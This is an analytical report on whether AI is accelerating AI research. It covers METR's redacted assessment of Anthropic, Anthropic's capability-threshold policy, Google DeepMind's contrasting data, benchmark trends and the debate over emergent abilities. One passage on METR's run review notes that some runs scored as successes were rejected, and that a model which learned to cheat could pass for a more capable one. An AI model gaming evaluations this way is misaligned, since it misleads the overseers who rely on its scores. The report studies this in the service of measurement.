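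Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material that METR saw but couldn't describe.

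METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared its main judgement, which implies that some didn't.

METR disclosed a few possible sources of bias. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

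### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is very uncertain. If the rate of progress is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Human research could have started the faster growth, and AI could have kept it going through the summer. METR thinks AI working without human help still couldn't produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, but researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting that this might soon change.

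Progress can speed up without help from AI. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst cited Epoch AI's finding that growth in its index nearly doubled in 2024, which he thinks was at least 18 months before coding models could help researchers much. He suggests that companies were scaling up methods on which they had spent very little. If so, the acceleration would be temporary, because spending on a method can quickly grow a hundredfold from a thousandth of the budget but not from a tenth.

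Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. Its effect is visible in figures published in December 2026 by Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect this number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples:

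| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart on the index, which is more than a year of progress on Anthropic's old trend. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. That is about 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's usual trend, and hardly any of the improvement came from the first stage of training.

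These examples make it plausible that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning could make the index rise faster. But Popst's explanation fits the acceleration of 2024 better than the recent one. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so recent growth is faster than growth in a period that already included much of the earlier speed-up. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

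Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. This weakens the argument that a surge in compute explains Anthropic's progress, though Mythos Preview could be one of the exceptions. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

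### From researcher uplift to overall pace

An uplift in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, if research compute stays fixed, software progress speeds up by the uplift raised to the power of 0.55, so doubling the pace of software progress takes an uplift of about 3.5 times.

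The compute for training brings in a second step. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of software quality and training compute, so their growth rates add up. If *s* is the share of past progress that came from software, and training compute keeps growing as before, then:

overall pace = s × (software speed-up) + (1 − s)

If software accounted for two-thirds of past progress, doubling the overall pace takes a software speed-up of 2.5, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. The table gives the uplift needed for three values of *s*:

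| Share of past progress from software | Software speed-up needed | Uplift needed, exponent 0.55 | Uplift needed, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2× | 3.5× | 4× |
| Two-thirds | 2.5× | 5.3× | 6.3× |
| Half | 3× | 7.4× | 9× |

Cotra uses an exponent of 0.5 and software speed-ups between 2 and 3, which gives her range of 4 to 9. If Kaplan is right that algorithms dominated, the first two rows are more accurate than the third.

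Cotra's estimate for the present is higher, at about 10. She means serial acceleration, as if researchers lived ten days for every day that passes outside. When research speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this. The number of staff can't suddenly grow twice as fast, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models.

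Anthropic's own conversion in April 2026 was much more cautious. Its staff reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview, which the company translated into less than a doubling of the overall pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace equals the uplift raised to a fixed exponent, that exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would raise the pace by about 30%.

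METR's result doesn't show which exponent is right, because a modest uplift with a high exponent predicts almost the same pace as a large uplift with a low one, and nobody knows the uplift well enough to choose between them. METR's estimates imply that AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. With an exponent of 0.55, reaching that pace requires an uplift of 2.7 if all progress comes from software, or about 3.8 if two-thirds of it does. An uplift of 2.7 is within the range of 1.5 to 3 that Anthropic's code output seemed to support for the second quarter of 2026. But with an exponent of 0.19, the twelvefold uplift that staff report would raise the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, which is also close to METR's result.

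Another doubling of uplift would raise software progress by almost half if the exponent is high, but would add only about 14% to the overall pace if it is low. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which favours a higher exponent, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

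### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In the April 2026 version, a model could cross it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic specified that only the speedup due to AI counted, since more staff or compute could also raise the overall pace. It wanted the threshold to apply early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast.

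In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate research. A survey limited to whether a model could replace a junior researcher would not detect this, because an assistant that can't replace anyone may still make everyone faster.

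In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

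The figure of 1.97 was below the threshold of two, but the gap was tiny compared with the uncertainty. Readers of the public report couldn't know how close it was. In its review of that report, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The policy's wording had also changed in July. In Cotra's summary, the new threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research. The April version counted only observed acceleration. METR's estimates fall slightly short of the strict April definition, because they attribute to AI a speedup of about 1.7 times, below the required 2. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the July threshold.

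In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the company's pace.

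Forecasts of this kind had recently been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR found more acceleration than it expected, which makes it less likely that its staff's expectations produced the result.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

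Google DeepMind looked for the same effect and reported no significant speed-up. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them.

Google DeepMind's recent model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in April, when it attributed Mythos Preview's jump to human research, but six months later METR still found faster growth. An above-trend score with such an explanation could therefore be a one-off jump or the start of faster growth, and Google DeepMind will need several more models to tell which.

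Progress may also have sped up more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind. METR's lower estimate for all developers, 1.4, is what one would expect if Anthropic had sped up a lot and others only a little. Anthropic's staff may use agents more heavily, or the work that limits progress at Google DeepMind may be harder to hand over to AI. The indices also contain different benchmarks, and Anthropic's result shows how much a slope can depend on the choice of benchmarks.

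In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If new ideas become harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its models improving at the same rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort while the index continues to rise in a straight line. A steady trend shows that AI hasn't raised the pace of progress above its old level, but it doesn't show how much slower progress would have been without AI.

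## Where the measurements agree and disagree about steps

Growth in Anthropic's capability index sped up over the past year, while Google DeepMind's index rose at a steady rate. Measurements of machine-learning work also disagree. The table below gives the main measurements at five dates. For tests, each cell shows the best result from a model or agent available by that date.

| Measurement | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
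|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, runs passed | 9% | 44% | 62% | 97% | |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 5 minutes to 1 hour | 3.6 hours | 6.6 hours | At least 16 hours | About 40 hours |
| MLE-bench, medal rate | 17% | 34% | 60% | 61% to 79% | 71% to 79% |
| CORE-Bench, as first published | 22% | 51% | 95% | | |
| CORE-Bench v1.1, OpenAI models | | 85% | 95% | 97% | |
| Anthropic's training speed-up | | 4× | 16× | 61× | 70× (June) |
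| Model's next research step preferred | | | 51% | 64% | |
| Developers' time per task with AI | | 19% more (early 2025) | 4% to 18% less | | |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 1× | | 2.5× | 5.8× to 8× | |
| Anthropic's capability index | On trend | On trend | On trend | 5.8 points above trend | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 |

The MLE-bench ranges for 2026 depend on whether Dalpha's result counts.

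Growth was mostly steady from late 2024 to mid-2025, and only RE-Bench's pass rate jumped. The medal rate on MLE-bench rose by about two percentage points a month. The time horizon doubled about every three months between February and August 2025, so any increase in its growth rate came before February.

In the second half of 2025, the top scores on the two public leaderboards jumped, by 26 points on MLE-bench and 44 on CORE-Bench. Most tests with a more stable set-up showed no such jump. The time horizon grew a little more slowly than before, and Anthropic's training speed-up stayed close to its exponential trend. OpenAI's models gained ten points on CORE-Bench v1.1, though they had little room to gain more. PaperBench was an exception, with OpenAI's models rising from 24% to 40% in three months. On balance, the leaderboard jumps reflect scaffolds and grading more than improvements in the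 models.

The strongest evidence for a step is from between late 2025 and April 2026, when RE-Bench's pass rate, Anthropic's code output and Anthropic's capability index all rose sharply. Over the same months, the time horizon and the training speed-up grew at close to their recent rates. The RE-Bench jump also appears when pass rates are converted to odds, or passes per failure. The record odds grew eightfold in the nine months to July 2025, doubled in the next four months, and then grew twentyfold in under three. The last figure is imprecise because it depends on roughly one failed run in 39, but with three failures the odds would still have grown sevenfold.

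However, all of these jumps came from Claude models, so they are not independent evidence. OpenAI's pass rate on RE-Bench fell over the same period. The jumps suggest that something changed at Anthropic, but they are much weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

From April to autumn 2026, only the capability index shows a bend. The time horizon kept growing at the same pace, the medal rate rose slowly if at all, and the training speed-up barely increased before its series ended in June. RE-Bench scores had no room left to rise. Unlike the public tests, the index also includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. If the change were a single step, such estimates should shrink as newer models return to the old rate. The estimate instead grew to 1.9, which favours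 a lasting bend, though the two figures may not use the same method.

### Six causes of an apparent step

| Cause | Example | What remains after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between releases | The time horizon went from 16 to 40 hours in 2026 | Growth at the usual rate |
| New scaffold | Famou-Agent 2.0 won 16 points more medals than its predecessor | The same model |
| Pass mark crossed | Claude models passed Anthropic's 4× mark for training speed in autumn 2025 | Fast growth before and after the mark |
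| Corrected test | Regrading raised a CORE-Bench score from 78% to 95% | The same answers from the agent |
| Wider adoption | Code per Anthropic engineer was flat until 2024, then grew 2.5-fold in a year | An unknown gain from better models |
| Departure from trend | Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend | A gain that later models kept |

The release gap is the easiest of these to miss. An increase from 16 hours to 40 is 1.3 doublings, which takes a little over five months if the horizon doubles every four months. The increase looks like a leap because the table has no entries in between. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it has no time horizon for, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

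Corrections can also shrink a step. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and later lowered it to 12. METR also lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5, so the gap between the two models shrank only from 1.45 doublings to 1.29. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes. Without that review, a model that had learned to cheat could be mistaken for one that could do longer tasks.

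Whether to discount a step depends on what the reader wants to know. A better scaffold or wider adoption changes how much work AI does even if no model has improved, while regrading a test changes only the score.

### Can the scoring rule create a sudden ability?

Researchers were arguing about sudden gains before agents could do much machine-learning work. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

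Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its design was at fault. Google's much larger PaLM later did better than chance without a major design change.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation, the same all-or-nothing effect as in the earlier example of a ten-part task. For an answer with *L* parts, each right with probability *p*, accuracy is roughly:

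accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite a striking case, in which accuracy at adding three-digit numbers went from 1% to 8% to 80% as models grew. If each answer has four digits, the formula gives the accuracy per digit:

| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
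| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models, and by about 19 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling between the first two models and 11 between the last two, so the apparent acceleration becomes a slowdown when accuracy is measured per digit. These figures are approximate because the formula treats errors in different digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue.

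Schaeffer and colleagues tested their idea on GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly rather than in jumps. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely. In simple image models, they produced sudden "abilities" by choosing a strict enough cut-off.

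### Replies and later work

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that small models were improving on a finer measure while their scores stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer, not get a long chain of parts right.

Berti and colleagues object to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong digits. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as French-to-English translation, on which scores jumped even with partial credit.

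*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives stronger evidence that finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. It used measures without a cut-off, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct option, and performance still improved sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed how both sides could be partly right. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and in the random numbers used in training, then tested them on adding longer numbers than they had been trained on. At many sizes, some models learned the skill and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one model of each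 size could have seen a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on luck.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in language models taking the MMLU exam. They reset part of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. With a small share of exam questions in the training data, some copies scored near zero and others at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low scorers hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The split remained on a measure without a cut-off. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps in small language models to the model learning which earlier words to draw on for the task. The abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training.

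Performance changes much more smoothly across large collections of models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks that found no sharp transition with size on any benchmark. The evidence best supports the view that all-or-nothing scoring explains many reported jumps, that a single model can still acquire a single skill suddenly, and that averages over many models or skills usually change gradually.

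### From model size to calendar time

These studies mostly compare models of different sizes, while the table of measurements compares models from different dates. Newer models also differ in training methods and scaffolds, so only part of the debate applies to the table.

The argument about scoring applies fully here, because it doesn't depend on why the models differ. CORE-Bench's all-or-nothing scoring should make progress look more sudden than PaperBench's partial credit. Small samples can also hide early progress. An agent with a true pass rate of 2% would fail 40 runs in a row about 45% of the time, so GPT-4o's 0% on RE-Bench doesn't prove that it had no ability.

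Thresholds in size or pretraining loss transfer poorly between models, because models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o1 do. A forecaster who knew the loss at which an ability usually appears could still be wrong about when it will appear if a company found a better way to train models after pretraining.

Luck may also decide which release first shows a particular skill, because a company usually can't afford to train its largest model hundreds of times. Tests with many tasks average out some of that luck. If a model has an independent 50% chance of mastering each task, its score has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points on RE-Bench's seven tasks and about three on METR's 228. Real tasks share skills, so the difference is smaller in practice, but tests with few tasks will still tend to show more jumps.

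*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that mixing easy and hard tasks can create a threshold in the average score that doesn't appear in either group alone. It recommends using continuous scores where possible and separating tasks by difficulty.

### Thresholds along a smooth trend

An agent whose score rises evenly can still overtake human experts abruptly. In this invented example, experts score 0.6 on average after a working day, and the agent gains 0.2 with each release. The last two columns give the share of experts the agent beats if expert scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

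| Release | Agent's score | Experts beaten, scores close together | Experts beaten, scores far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 84% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 84% |

An agent overtakes experts gradually if their abilities differ widely, but if they are nearly equal, it goes from beating few of them to beating most in a single release. The experts on RE-Bench differed a lot, so agents probably overtook them one by one. METR's single pass mark makes the change look more abrupt.

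A company's decision can change even more abruptly. If the company always gives a job to whoever does it better, the agent gets none of the work at 0.59 and all of it at 0.61.

The threshold is still real when the all-or-nothing rule comes from the work itself rather than a researcher's choice of metric. A training script fails whether it has one fatal bug or ten, and an engineer can stop checking an agent's work only when it is reliable enough. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible. They show that a model's usefulness can change suddenly without a sudden change in the model itself.

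The choice of measure also matters for forecasting. Suppose someone had seen only the two smaller models in the addition example and wanted to predict how large a model would have to be to get 80% of the answers right. If the whole-answer score kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of size, the model would need about 37 trillion parameters. Extending the accuracy per digit instead gives about 57 billion. The model that scored 80% had 175 billion, so the first forecast is off by a factor of more than 200 and the second by a factor of three.

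A forecaster can anticipate a threshold only if parts of the work can be scored separately. That is often possible in machine-learning engineering but so far not in research judgement, so a threshold in research judgement could arrive with much less warning.
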